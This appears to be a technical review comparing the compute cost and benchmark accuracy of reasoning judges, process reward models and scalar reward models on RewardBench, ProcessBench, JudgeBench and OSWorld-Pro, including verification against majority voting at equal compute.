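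Mixture-of-experts judges can process more tokens than dense judges of the same size for the same compute. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30B parameters but only about 3B active. This judge could process about 23,500 tokens with the compute INF-ORM uses on an average RM-Bench item. The team rewarded a judgment only if its verdict was right, and then in proportion to how well its reasons matched those of human annotators. The judge averaged 84.6 over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 80.3 when only the verdict was rewarded. The same change raised a dense 14B judge from 76.8 to 82.9. The 8B Skywork scalar model averages 78.0 on those two benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' table, so if the JudgeBench scores are comparable, the 14B judge beats it only when trained with the added reward for reasons.

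## Checking maths step by step: 7B reasoning verifiers against a 72B scalar one

In maths, each step of a solution is either sound or not, so a judge can check individual steps as well as pick the better of two responses. A process reward model scores each step. A system can use these scores to choose among finished solutions or to abandon a bad one partway through.

The leading scalar model in early 2025 was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from Alibaba's Qwen team. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) describes how the team built it. The model's output layer returns a score at the last token of each step, so one pass through a solution gives all the scores. To label the training data, the team had language models continue each partial solution eight times, and counted a step as correct if any attempt reached the known answer. A 72B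 chat model then checked the same solutions, and the team kept only those where both methods agreed on where the first error was.

In this section, a reasoning verifier is a reasoning judge that checks solutions. It writes an analysis of each step and then decides whether the step is correct.

The usual test is ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, gathered 3,400 solutions to problems from four collections: GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Experts marked the first error in each. The score for each collection is

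F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

where E is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and C is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A model that approves everything scores zero.

### What reasoning, code and voting add

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that their 7B reasoning verifier beats the 72B Qwen model on this test. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and then a short Python program to check the calculations. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text, and the verifier then answers "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the step's score. Voting@8 averages this score over eight runs, and a step counts as wrong if the average is below 0.5.

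The training data came from the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set. Zhao and colleagues sampled solutions and estimated the chance of reaching the right answer before and after each step. They marked a step as good if the chance afterwards was at least 0.8 times the chance before. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the example analyses and programs. Zhao and colleagues discarded about half the solutions because QwQ-32B's judgments didn't match the estimated labels, which left 23,000 examples. They used these to fine-tune the Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

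| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B answer-only verifier, same data as GenPRM | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (scalar) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one sample | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scalar) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, voting@8 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

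GenPRM-7B scores 3.1 points below the 72B model with one sample and 2.2 points above it with eight, so its overall win depends on voting. Even with eight samples, it scores 6.3 points lower on GSM8K, but it scores 4.1 to 5.7 points higher on the other three problem sets. Of the four, only MATH supplied training problems, and GenPRM's lead there is no larger than on Omni-MATH, so overlap with training problems probably doesn't explain the win.

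Reasoning accounts for most of GenPRM's gain over the answer-only verifier. Analysis and code together add 15.2 points with one sample, and voting adds another 5.3. Zhao and colleagues tested analysis and code separately only with eight votes. Reasoning in words alone scored 78.8. Adding code to the training data raised this to 79.3, writing programs at test time raised it to 79.9, and running them raised it to 80.5, a total gain of 1.7 points from code. Writing and running code without any analysis in words scored 69.6.

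The 2.2-point lead over the 72B model also depends on how the training steps were labelled. Zhao and colleagues compared four thresholds on ProcessBench itself, and 0.8 gave the best score. The other three give between 78.7 and 79.0 at eight votes. With the conventional rule, which accepts any step from which the right answer is still reachable, the score is 78.5, only 0.2 points above the 72B model.

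Better training data can improve a verifier a lot without written reasoning. The 7B scalar model scores 13.5 points above the answer-only verifier, nearly as large a gain as GenPRM gets from analysis and code with one sample. The comparison is rough because the two models started from different base models.

### How many tokens the 7B verifier can afford

Zhao and colleagues report that GenPRM wrote an average of 345 tokens per step and 2,771 per solution when checking answers to MATH problems. The estimates below assume that it read 700 tokens per solution, made up of a 100-token problem and eight steps of 75 tokens each. Eight steps is close to the ProcessBench average of 7.56. The estimates also assume that the 32B version of GenPRM writes as much as the 7B one.

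| Verifier | Tokens processed | FLOPs per solution (trillions) | Relative to the 72B model | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 700 | 10 | 0.10 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one sample | 3,470 | 49 | 0.48 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 700 | 101 | 1.00 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, one sample | 3,470 | 222 | 2.2 | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight samples | 27,800 | 389 | 3.9 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight samples | 27,800 | 1,777 | 17.6 | 82.6 |

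GenPRM-7B uses less compute than the 72B model when it scores lower, and about four times as much when it scores higher. Caching does little to reduce the compute for the eight samples, because each run places its own analysis between steps, so the runs can share only the problem and the first step.

The break-even point follows from setting the two costs equal. If the verifier draws k samples, reads L tokens and writes w tokens for each of S steps, then

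7 × k × (L + S × w) = 72 × L

w = (L / S) × (72 / 7k − 1)

With L = 700 and S = 8, the 7B verifier uses less compute than the 72B scalar model until it writes about 810 tokens per step with one sample, or 25 with eight. If all eight runs could share one reading of the solution, the limit would be about 100. GenPRM's 345 tokens per step are well below the one-sample limit but far above both eight-sample limits. The limits rise in proportion to the amount of text per step, but for eight samples without a shared reading to break even at 345 written tokens, the verifier would have to read about 1,200 tokens per step.

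With the compute the 72B model uses, GenPRM-7B can generate about two samples, but Zhao and colleagues give no score for two samples. If each doubling of the samples added the same number of points, two samples would score about 77.0 and four about 78.7. If that guess is right, the small verifier would trail the 72B model by about a point at equal compute and would need nearly twice the compute to match it.

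A verifier could save tokens by stopping at the first error, since about 65% of ProcessBench solutions contain one, often in an early step. If this halved GenPRM-7B's work, eight samples would still use 1.9 times as much compute as the 72B model. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) saves tokens by varying the verifier's effort. Its 14B verifier first makes several brief checks without extended reasoning and accepts the result if enough of them agree. Otherwise it makes long checks, one for every eight brief ones. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, it scored higher than its baseline while writing about a third as many tokens. The same saving would reduce the compute for GenPRM-7B's eight samples to 1.8 times that of the 72B model.

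On a single H100, GenPRM-7B would take at least 11.6 seconds to write one sample, plus the time to run its programs, while the arithmetic for the 72B model's score would take about a tenth of a second.

### The same contest without training

DeepSeek's reasoning models can check steps without being trained as verifiers. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested the 7B and 32B models from which Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM. The 7B model scored 54.5 on ProcessBench when it checked a whole solution in one pass. Using a separate call for each step raised the score to 64.8, and voting over those calls raised it to 73.7. This matches the 7B scalar model's score but is 4.6 points below the 72B scalar model's. Training therefore contributed substantially to GenPRM-7B's score of 80.5 with eight votes.

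At 32B, training made no visible difference. The untrained model scored 78.6 with a separate call for each step and 82.8 with voting, while GenPRM-32B scored 77.6 with one sample and 82.6 with eight. This supports the claim that a smaller reasoning model can find errors better than the 72B scalar model, and here it did so without any step labels. But using a 32B model makes the compute problem worse. On a 700-token solution, it can write only 875 tokens in total before it uses more compute than the 72B model. A separate call for each step produces seven or eight pieces of reasoning per solution, and eight votes on each step would produce about 60.

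*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* also found that checking each step separately beat taking eight votes on the whole solution, with roughly the same number of calls. The scores were 64.8 to 60.9 for the 7B model and 78.6 to 77.8 for the 32B model.

### What a ProcessBench lead is worth

The 72B model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* contains leading models' solutions to recent open-ended problems, and people spent more than 500 hours labelling those solutions. Beating the 72B model on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can check the work of the strongest models.

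A better ProcessBench score may not help much in choosing answers either. Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72B scalar model that scores whole solutions, and it reached only 38.9 on ProcessBench. Yet when each model picked the best of eight solutions, the scalar model averaged 68.9% over seven tests and the 72B process model 69.3%. Taking the most common answer without any verifier gave 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a strict verifier can reject a solution for a faulty step even though its answer would have counted as a success. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that ended in the right answer.

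For easy problems, the verifier may not need to process the solution's text. *HSRM* (2026) uses a tiny model that reads the internal results the solver stored while writing. On GSM8K, it matched the 7B Qwen scalar model at choosing among the larger solvers' solutions, with about five orders of magnitude less compute for checking. HSRM needs access to the solver's internals, which users of a commercial model usually don't have.

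### ThinkPRM and its 8,000 labels

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue for reasoning verifiers on the grounds that they need fewer labels. The team had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which people labelled each step. They kept 1,000 checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label. These contain about 8,100 step labels, not counting labels used only to reject a check. Fine-tuning a 14B reasoning model on these checks to produce the verifier, ThinkPRM, took 1.5 hours on one A100 chip.

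As a baseline, Khalifa and colleagues trained a scalar process model from the same 14B base on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM-14B scored 87.3 and 85.7 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, beating the scalar model by up to 8 points. These scores are not comparable with GenPRM's because they only measure how well ThinkPRM classified whole solutions as correct or incorrect, a task on which random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7.

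Much of what ThinkPRM learned from so few examples seems to be how to finish with a usable verdict. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model failed to give one on 13.3% of the OlympiadBench solutions, often because it repeated itself or kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Fine-tuning cut this to 2.3% and raised the score from 72.8 to 87.3. For the 1.5B model, unusable verdicts fell from 51.4% to 1.4%, and the score rose from 5.0 to 76.3.

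ThinkPRM also did better outside maths, although it was fine-tuned only on maths data. It beat the scalar model by 8 points at selecting answers to physics questions from GPQA and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. But the tests had only 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems.

The scalar model was a weak baseline by 2025 standards. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B scalar model on PRM800K alone, and it scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, while a 7B model trained with their own recipe scored 73.5. For search in maths, Khalifa and colleagues also compared their 1.5B verifier with two published scalar models, but Zhao and colleagues list those at only 31.5 and 26.6 on ProcessBench. Khalifa and colleagues' results show that a verifier trained on 8,000 labels with written reasoning can beat one trained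 on 712,000 labels without it, but not that it can beat a scalar model trained with the best methods.

None of their tests gives a scalar model the same compute. One test, on 200 Omni-MATH problems, compares ThinkPRM with the untrained reasoning model when both write the same number of tokens, and ThinkPRM leads by 7.2 points. Another compares two ways of using ThinkPRM, and running several independent checks did slightly better than having the model revisit a single check.

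ThinkPRM's checks were mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. On a 700-token solution, ThinkPRM would therefore use 2.4 to 8.1 times as much compute as the scalar model of the same size. A comparison at equal compute would need a scalar model with about 34B to 114B parameters, trained on the same labels.

### Saved labels against extra tokens

Khalifa and colleagues concede that written checks take extra compute but argue that the better results justify it. The savings on labels may also offset the extra compute, depending on the price of a label and how often the verifier runs.

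If a human step label costs 10 cents, 704,000 fewer labels save about $70,000. If ThinkPRM-14B writes 3,000 tokens per check at 30 cents per million tokens, a rate between those that Erdil cites for Llama 3 8B and 70B, each check costs an extra 0.09 cents, and the saving covers about 78 million checks. That is more than most research projects need, though a large company could exceed it. In a new field where only experts can label the steps, the labels would cost more and the saving would cover more checks.

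Machine-made labels change the result. If a 7B model makes eight attempts to finish each partial solution, at an assumed 300 tokens per attempt, each label takes 2,400 tokens. Making 704,000 labels then takes only as much compute as about 280,000 ThinkPRM-14B checks add. Having a 72B model check the labels too, as the Qwen team did, might double that figure. This second check matters for quality, because Zhang and colleagues' verifier scored only 40.1 on ProcessBench when trained on labels from completions alone, even with 860,000 solutions. PRM800K is already public, so anyone training a maths verifier today saves nothing by leaving most of it unused.

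GenPRM saved less labelling work than its 23,000 examples suggest, because machines labelled both its training data and the Qwen models'. Zhao and colleagues put the Qwen models' training set at about 344,000 examples, but the true number may be nearer 1.5 million, the number left after Zhang and colleagues filtered a set of 3 million solutions. If so, GenPRM's team labelled about 64 times fewer solutions. But they drew 32 to 128 completions for each step, while the Qwen team drew eight, so their total number of completions would be only 4 to 16 times smaller.

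More labels still help both kinds of verifier. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM did better on MATH problems when trained on 65,000 checks than on 1,000, but somewhat worse outside maths. Filtering checks by the final answer alone gave them twice as many examples but a substantially worse verifier. Later work has tried to make labels easier to obtain. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, trains verifiers with and without written reasoning on labels that need no known answers. But in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench score, which the paper attributes to the model's large supply of step labels.

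## More thinking or more parameters: tests within one model family

The comparisons so far are between a small judge from one developer and a large model from another, so the models differ in base model and training data as well as size. Alibaba's Qwen3 family avoids much of this problem because it comes in several sizes and written reasoning can be turned on or off in the same model. Researchers can therefore give the same response pairs to a small model that reasons and a larger one that doesn't. These are general chat models with no special training as judges, and the larger model is also used as a judge, not as a scalar reward model. The tests therefore measure how well reasoning substitutes for parameters, but provide only indirect evidence of how small judges compare with scalar models.

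### Three sizes with reasoning on and off

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on RewardBench. They presented each pair of responses in both orders and counted each order separately, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
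| 0.6B with reasoning | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 1.7B with reasoning | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| 4B | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| 4B with reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Reasoning adds about ten points to the average score at every model size. It adds 19 to 21 points in the Reasoning category, which consists of maths and code, but almost nothing in Safety for the two smaller models.

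Reasoning multiplies a judge's compute by 1.3 to 4.3, depending on how much of the work is reading. On a Chat item, the 4B judge spends 4.5 trillion operations on reading. Writing takes another 0.8 trillion without reasoning and 3.4 trillion with it, so reasoning roughly quadruples the compute for writing but raises the total by a factor of 1.5. The 4.3 comes from the 0.6B model in the Reasoning category, where it writes about 34 times as much with reasoning as without.

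The ratios also depend on the baseline. Without reasoning, the two larger judges still use 16% to 24% of their compute for writing, so they are not strictly answer-only judges. Compared with a judge that only read the item, the 1.7B model's ratio in the Reasoning category would be 3.8 instead of 2.9.

### The 1.7B model with reasoning against the 4B model without

Jayarao and colleagues compare each model with itself, but their figures also allow a comparison across sizes. Their absolute FLOP counts can't be used directly for this, because they list the same number of FLOPs for reading in all three models, although the largest has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smallest. The ratios within each size are still usable, and the 2N rule gives the ratio between sizes.

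If the 1.7B and 4B models process the same number of tokens when neither reasons, the 1.7B model uses 1.7/4, or 0.425, of the 4B model's compute. The two models' verdicts differ in length by at most 11%, which supports this assumption. Multiplying 0.425 by the increase in compute from reasoning gives 0.57 times the 4B model's compute on Chat and Safety, 0.69 on Chat Hard and 1.23 on Reasoning. If each category had the same number of items, the small judge would use about a fifth less compute overall.

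The 1.7B judge uses slightly less compute than the larger model. It scores nearly ten points higher on Reasoning and the same on Chat Hard, but two points lower on Chat and 12.5 points lower on Safety. Its average is 1.2 points lower when every category has equal weight. However, Reasoning contains 1,431 of RewardBench's 2,985 items, and when categories are weighted by size, the 1.7B judge leads by 1.4 points. At this scale, then, adding reasoning works about as well overall as adding parameters, but it works worse on Safety and better in maths and code.

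The same comparison one size down goes worse for the smaller model. The 0.6B judge with reasoning beats the 1.7B judge without it on Reasoning (70.3 to 65.8) and ties on Chat Hard, but it loses by 23 points on Safety and by 5.6 points on average.

The 0.6B model seems too small to judge Chat Hard and Safety, where it scores below 50% with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, part of the shortfall comes from outputs that lacked a verdict in the required format (7.0% on Chat Hard and 4.3% on Safety). If those counted as errors, the verdicts it did give were right almost exactly half the time. Reasoning therefore can't make up for missing ability in these categories, although it helps the model a lot with maths and code.

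### Cheaper kinds of help

Without reasoning, taking three votes raised the 4B judge's average by 0.9 points and the 1.7B judge's by 0.5, less than a tenth of what reasoning adds. Voting tripled the compute, or multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.5 for the 4B judge with a cache.

A rubric did much better on Safety. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a short checklist for each subset of the benchmark, and with it the 1.7B judge scored 84.5 without reasoning. That matches the plain 4B judge for about half the compute. The checklists also raised the 4B judge's score to 95.3, well above the 87.7 it reached with reasoning. However, they contain part of the answer. The checklist for dangerous requests lists refusal as the correct behaviour, which is often what the judge has to work out. Someone grading a stream of unsorted requests would have to classify each one before choosing a checklist.

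Giving the plain 4B judge reference answers from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised its average to 85.3. This increased the judge's own compute by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6, not counting the compute Sonnet used to write the answers.

### Gains that depend on the task

Jayarao and colleagues also counted how often only one mode of the 4B judge was right. In the Reasoning category, the reasoning mode alone was right on 16.6% of items and the plain mode alone on 1.7%. In the Chat category the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so reasoning introduced about two errors for every three it corrected.

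Zhang and colleagues saw the same split across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, and two of their examples show how it arises. The answer to one JudgeBench problem depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The plain judge preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, although that response miscounted the contribution of 49. The reasoning judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and picked the other response. On a question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the plain judge chose the correct response, but the reasoning judge accepted a wrong option as the answer and chose the other response.

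The benefit of reasoning therefore depends on what a benchmark contains. Maths and code make up 48% of RewardBench. Half of JudgeBench is knowledge questions, and maths is a tenth of RewardBench 2.

Zhang and colleagues report overall results for three sizes:

| Qwen3 judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Written tokens, relative to no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
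| 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
| 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 |

The multiples in the last column look much worse than those from Jayarao and colleagues, mainly because they leave out reading. The multiples for Jayarao and colleagues' 1.7B judge would be 2.7 to 9.2 if counted the same way.

Whether reasoning helps more than extra parameters depends on the judge's size. The 1.7B judge with reasoning scores 3.6 points below the 4B judge without it, but the 4B judge with reasoning scores 4.3 points above the 8B judge without it. In this test, going from 4B to 8B without reasoning gained almost nothing, so even a modest gain from reasoning was larger.

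The compute for these two comparisons depends on how much the plain judges write, and Zhang and colleagues prompt them for a "short explanation". The estimates here assume that plain judges of all sizes read 1,000 tokens per item and write explanations of the same length. The 4B judge with reasoning uses less compute than the plain 8B judge if the explanation is under about 235 tokens, which is plausible. The 1.7B judge with reasoning uses less compute than the plain 4B judge only if the explanation is under about 80 tokens, so it probably uses more, and it also scores lower.

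Zhang and colleagues found that larger models could gain less from a perfect choice between the two modes, because their plain verdicts are already right more often.

### Choosing a mode under a budget

To capture that headroom, Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small network that decides for each item whether the judge should reason. Their method, RACER, sets this up as a constrained problem:

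maximise the expected share of correct verdicts, subject to expected cost ≤ C

C is the token budget, measured in multiples of what the plain judge generates. Training penalizes token use with a weight λ, which increases whenever use exceeds the budget. In effect, the router turns reasoning on when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds λ times the extra token use. The training data consist of about 40,000 response pairs, with a record of whether each mode was right and how many tokens it generated.

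A router trained on one mix of questions can fail on another. To guard against this, RACER gives extra weight in training to items that the chosen mode gets wrong and, optionally, to items that use a lot of compute. When a router was trained on items that used little compute and tested on items that used more, weighting by compute kept it within the budget but lowered accuracy.

With a budget of 4, the routed 4B judge scored 85.8 while writing 3.4 times as much as the plain judge. That is 0.7 points below its score when reasoning on every item, with a little over half the tokens written. The 8B judge scored 90.0 with routing, compared with 87.9 with reasoning always on, because the router can also keep reasoning from overturning a correct verdict. The 1.7B judge scored only 72.2 because its reasoning runs so long that a budget of 4 covers little of it. Other routing methods came within 0.6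 to 1.1 points of RACER, so most of the benefit comes from routing itself.

However, the budget leaves out the router's own compute, which can cancel the saving. The router bases its decision on a numerical summary of the prompt and responses, and a separate 4B model has to read all the text to produce that summary. With a 1,000-token input and a 200-token plain explanation, the routed 4B judge and this extra reading would together use about 1.2 times the compute of reasoning on every item. For the 1.7B judge, the router's reading takes more than twice the compute of the judge's own reading. Routing would still save time because the judge would write less. Wu and colleagues' hybrid judge avoids the extra reading by basing its decision on the judge's own first pass over the item.

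Asking the judge whether it needs to reason doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues tried this with judges of all three sizes, and each judge chose to reason on more than 99% of items.

### Judges that already have the answer

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about maths. It tested 16 judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters on eight datasets of maths, science and general questions. The judges marked solutions as correct or incorrect, with a limit of either 10 tokens or 8,192 tokens, which left room for reasoning. Of the 13 judges that ran under both limits, 8 were more accurate with the shorter limit on maths, and 8 were more accurate with the longer one on general questions.

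The likely explanation is that these judges are given the correct answer. Marking a maths solution then mostly means comparing two final answers, and the prompt for quick verdicts tells the judge to look only at those. Longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Jayarao and colleagues' judges usually had no reference answer and had to find the error themselves. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use reasoning judges on maths when they lack an answer key, but little reason when they have one.

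In the Qwen3 family, reasoning raised accuracy at 0.6B (from 67.9 to 76.4) and 1.7B (from 84.1 to 86.0), hardly changed it at 4B, and lowered it by about 1.5 points at 8B and 14B. At each step above 0.6B, moving to a larger model helped more than adding reasoning. For example, the 1.7B judge scored 86.0 with reasoning, while the 4B judge scored 87.6 without it.

As on RewardBench, this result depends on the weighting. The 1.7B judge with reasoning loses on all three maths datasets, by 2 to 9 points, and wins on the other five. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it wins by 90.3 to 71.4. The published average weights each dataset by its size. With equal weights, the 1.7B judge would lead by 87.8 to 85.2.

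Errors in the answer key may also be limiting the larger judges' scores. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a passage, all the Qwen3 and Phi-4 judges of 8B or more score between 79.2 and 79.7, with or without reasoning. Such similar scores would make sense if the program that decides which solutions are correct mislabelled about a fifth of them, but would be odd if the judges were making their own mistakes on a task where they can see the right answer. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge errors in that program, but only for a small fraction of problems. Mislabelling a fifth of the solutions would hide any advantage that reasoning or size gives the stronger judges.

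Laddha and colleagues tested majority voting with every possible panel of three from their five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. They attribute the small gain to shared errors, which a majority vote can't correct.

Their claim that quick verdicts save a factor of nearly 800 counts only output tokens and, like other such counts, needs to be corrected to include the input. A judge that reads 500 tokens and then writes all 8,192 uses 17 times the compute of a quick verdict, and one that reads 500 and writes 1,000 uses about three times the compute of a quick verdict.

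For open-ended quality, the effect of reasoning depends on whose ratings are used as the standard. Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 also comes in a version trained to reason at length. On 80 chatbot conversations, the reasoning version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.21 for plain Phi-4. On 1,600 summaries that people had rated, plain Phi-4 came slightly closer to the human scores (0.52 versus 0.48).

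### Effort levels in commercial models

The strongest case for more thinking over more parameters comes from a test of much larger judges on a much longer task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on full records of AI agents operating a computer, with a screenshot for each of about 55 steps per task. For each step, the judge labels which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The team compared these labels with more than 67,000 human ones.

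The judges were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, each tested at six levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, so Wang and colleagues infer from the prices that Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest. The scores below are F1 scores, and the average covers all four labels.

| Judge and effort | Progress | Completion | Average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
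| Luna, none | 53.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 | $9.53 |
| Luna, maximum | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 | $15.45 |
| Terra, none | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 | $95.36 |
| Terra, low | 61.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 | $97.74 |
| Terra, maximum | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 | $155.04 |
| Sol, none | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 | $188.99 |
| Sol, medium | 68.1 | 91.3 | 80.1 | $198.52 |
| Sol, maximum | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | $249.60 |

Terra at maximum effort beats Sol at medium effort and costs 22% less. Luna at maximum effort matches Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the cost, and beats Sol with reasoning turned off for a twelfth of the cost. But Terra with reasoning turned off beats Luna at any effort. It also does better than Terra at low, medium or high effort, so Terra's low setting is easy for Luna to match.

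More reasoning effort makes up for smaller size on the completion label but not on the progress label. At maximum effort, all three judges score between 93 and 95 on completion. On progress, Luna gains nothing from reasoning and stays 22 points behind Sol. People also find it harder to agree on progress. For example, a step that adds both a feature and a bug could reasonably count as progress or not.

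Extra thinking adds little compute here because the input is so long. A judge reads about 145,000 tokens per task, and Luna writes only 18,000 even at maximum effort. Maximum effort raises the number of tokens Luna processes by 11%, but it raises the bill by 62% because OpenAI charges more for written tokens. If the price gap between small and large judges reflects a real gap in size, a small judge can reason at length on an input this long and still use far less compute than a large one that only reads. The comparison may favour Luna because Wang and colleagues used that model in their early experiments on the judge's design.

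Reasoning adds proportionally more compute when inputs are short, but a small model can still do well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, matching GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The small model wrote a median of 3,319 tokens per judgment. For the same compute, a model with 12B active parameters could read JudgeBench's average input of 1,660 tokens but write nothing. If GPT-5.6 has more than 12B active parameters, the 4B judge matched it with fewer FLOPs. The 4B judge took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, about 170 times as long as a 4B model built to decide without generating text.

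Some judges gain nothing from thinking longer. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared judges' pass-or-fail decisions on proofs with reference grades. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84% of the grades whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens or 10,400, at four times the price. On a different sample of proofs, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting.

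## Equal-FLOP tests of solving and verifying together

The comparisons so far give each judge a fixed set of answers and count only the compute it uses to grade them. That is appropriate when the answers already exist, for instance when a researcher grades chatbots on a benchmark. But when a system generates many solutions to one problem and uses a verifier to choose among them, the compute used for checking could have produced more solutions. More solutions are useful even without a verifier, since the system can take the most common final answer (majority voting). In such a system, a verifier has to do better than majority voting with the extra solutions that the same compute could produce.

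### What a verified solution costs

Singhi and colleagues ran this test with one model in both roles. Llama 3.1 8B writes S solutions to a problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the same model writes V checks of each solution. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total compute, measured in solutions, is

C = S(1 + λV)

Majority voting uses no checks, so its compute is S. Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2 because they allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check. With 32 checks, each verified solution takes as much compute as 65 unverified ones, so four take as much as 260. The true ratio may be lower than 2, since they based it on token limits rather than measured lengths. At λ = 1, the four verified solutions would take as much compute as 132 unverified ones.

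To train the verifier, the team had GPT-4o check solutions to problems from MATH's training set with the correct solution in view, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. They then tested the system on 128 random problems from MATH's test set, with up to 256 solutions per problem and 32 checks of each. The system picks the solution with the highest average probability of "Yes".

Verification easily beats majority voting when the results are plotted against the number of solutions, because with 32 checks per solution it needs only a quarter as many solutions to match voting. When the same results are plotted against total compute, voting wins over most of the range. Verification needs 8 times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

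The formula explains the reversal. Verification uses a quarter as many solutions, but each takes 65 times the compute, so the total is about 16 times as high. The reported factor of 8 is lower, probably because using fewer checks per solution gives more accuracy for the same compute. Verification still overtakes voting eventually, because voting stops improving at about 128 solutions. By then the solver's most frequent answer is clear, and if it is wrong, more samples won't correct it. A verifier can still pick out a correct solution that few of the samples reached.

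The 3.8% gain seems to come from the largest setting tested, 256 solutions with 32 checks each. Voting reaches its best result with about 128 solutions, and 128 times that is 16,384, close to the 16,640 units of compute that the largest setting uses. If the gain is in percentage points, it amounts to about five of the 128 problems.

Checking solutions helps most on hard problems. On MATH's hardest level, 32 checks per solution raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting, while the gain was smaller on the easiest level.

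### The same test with other models

Singhi and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models, a reasoning model and harder questions, including some from AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year. The multiples below are relative to the compute that majority voting uses.

| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
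|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | success rate almost doubles | 256× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted verifier | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

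Voting does better at low budgets in every row of the table, and that consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain. The gains are small and the tests are short. A gain of 2.5 percentage points is less than one of the 30 AIME problems, and between one and two of the 64 GPQA questions tested.

The fine-tuned 8B verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt to reach the same success rate. In most cases, a verifier needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, which suggests that single checks are noisy. Singhi and colleagues expect verification to need less compute as models get better at it.

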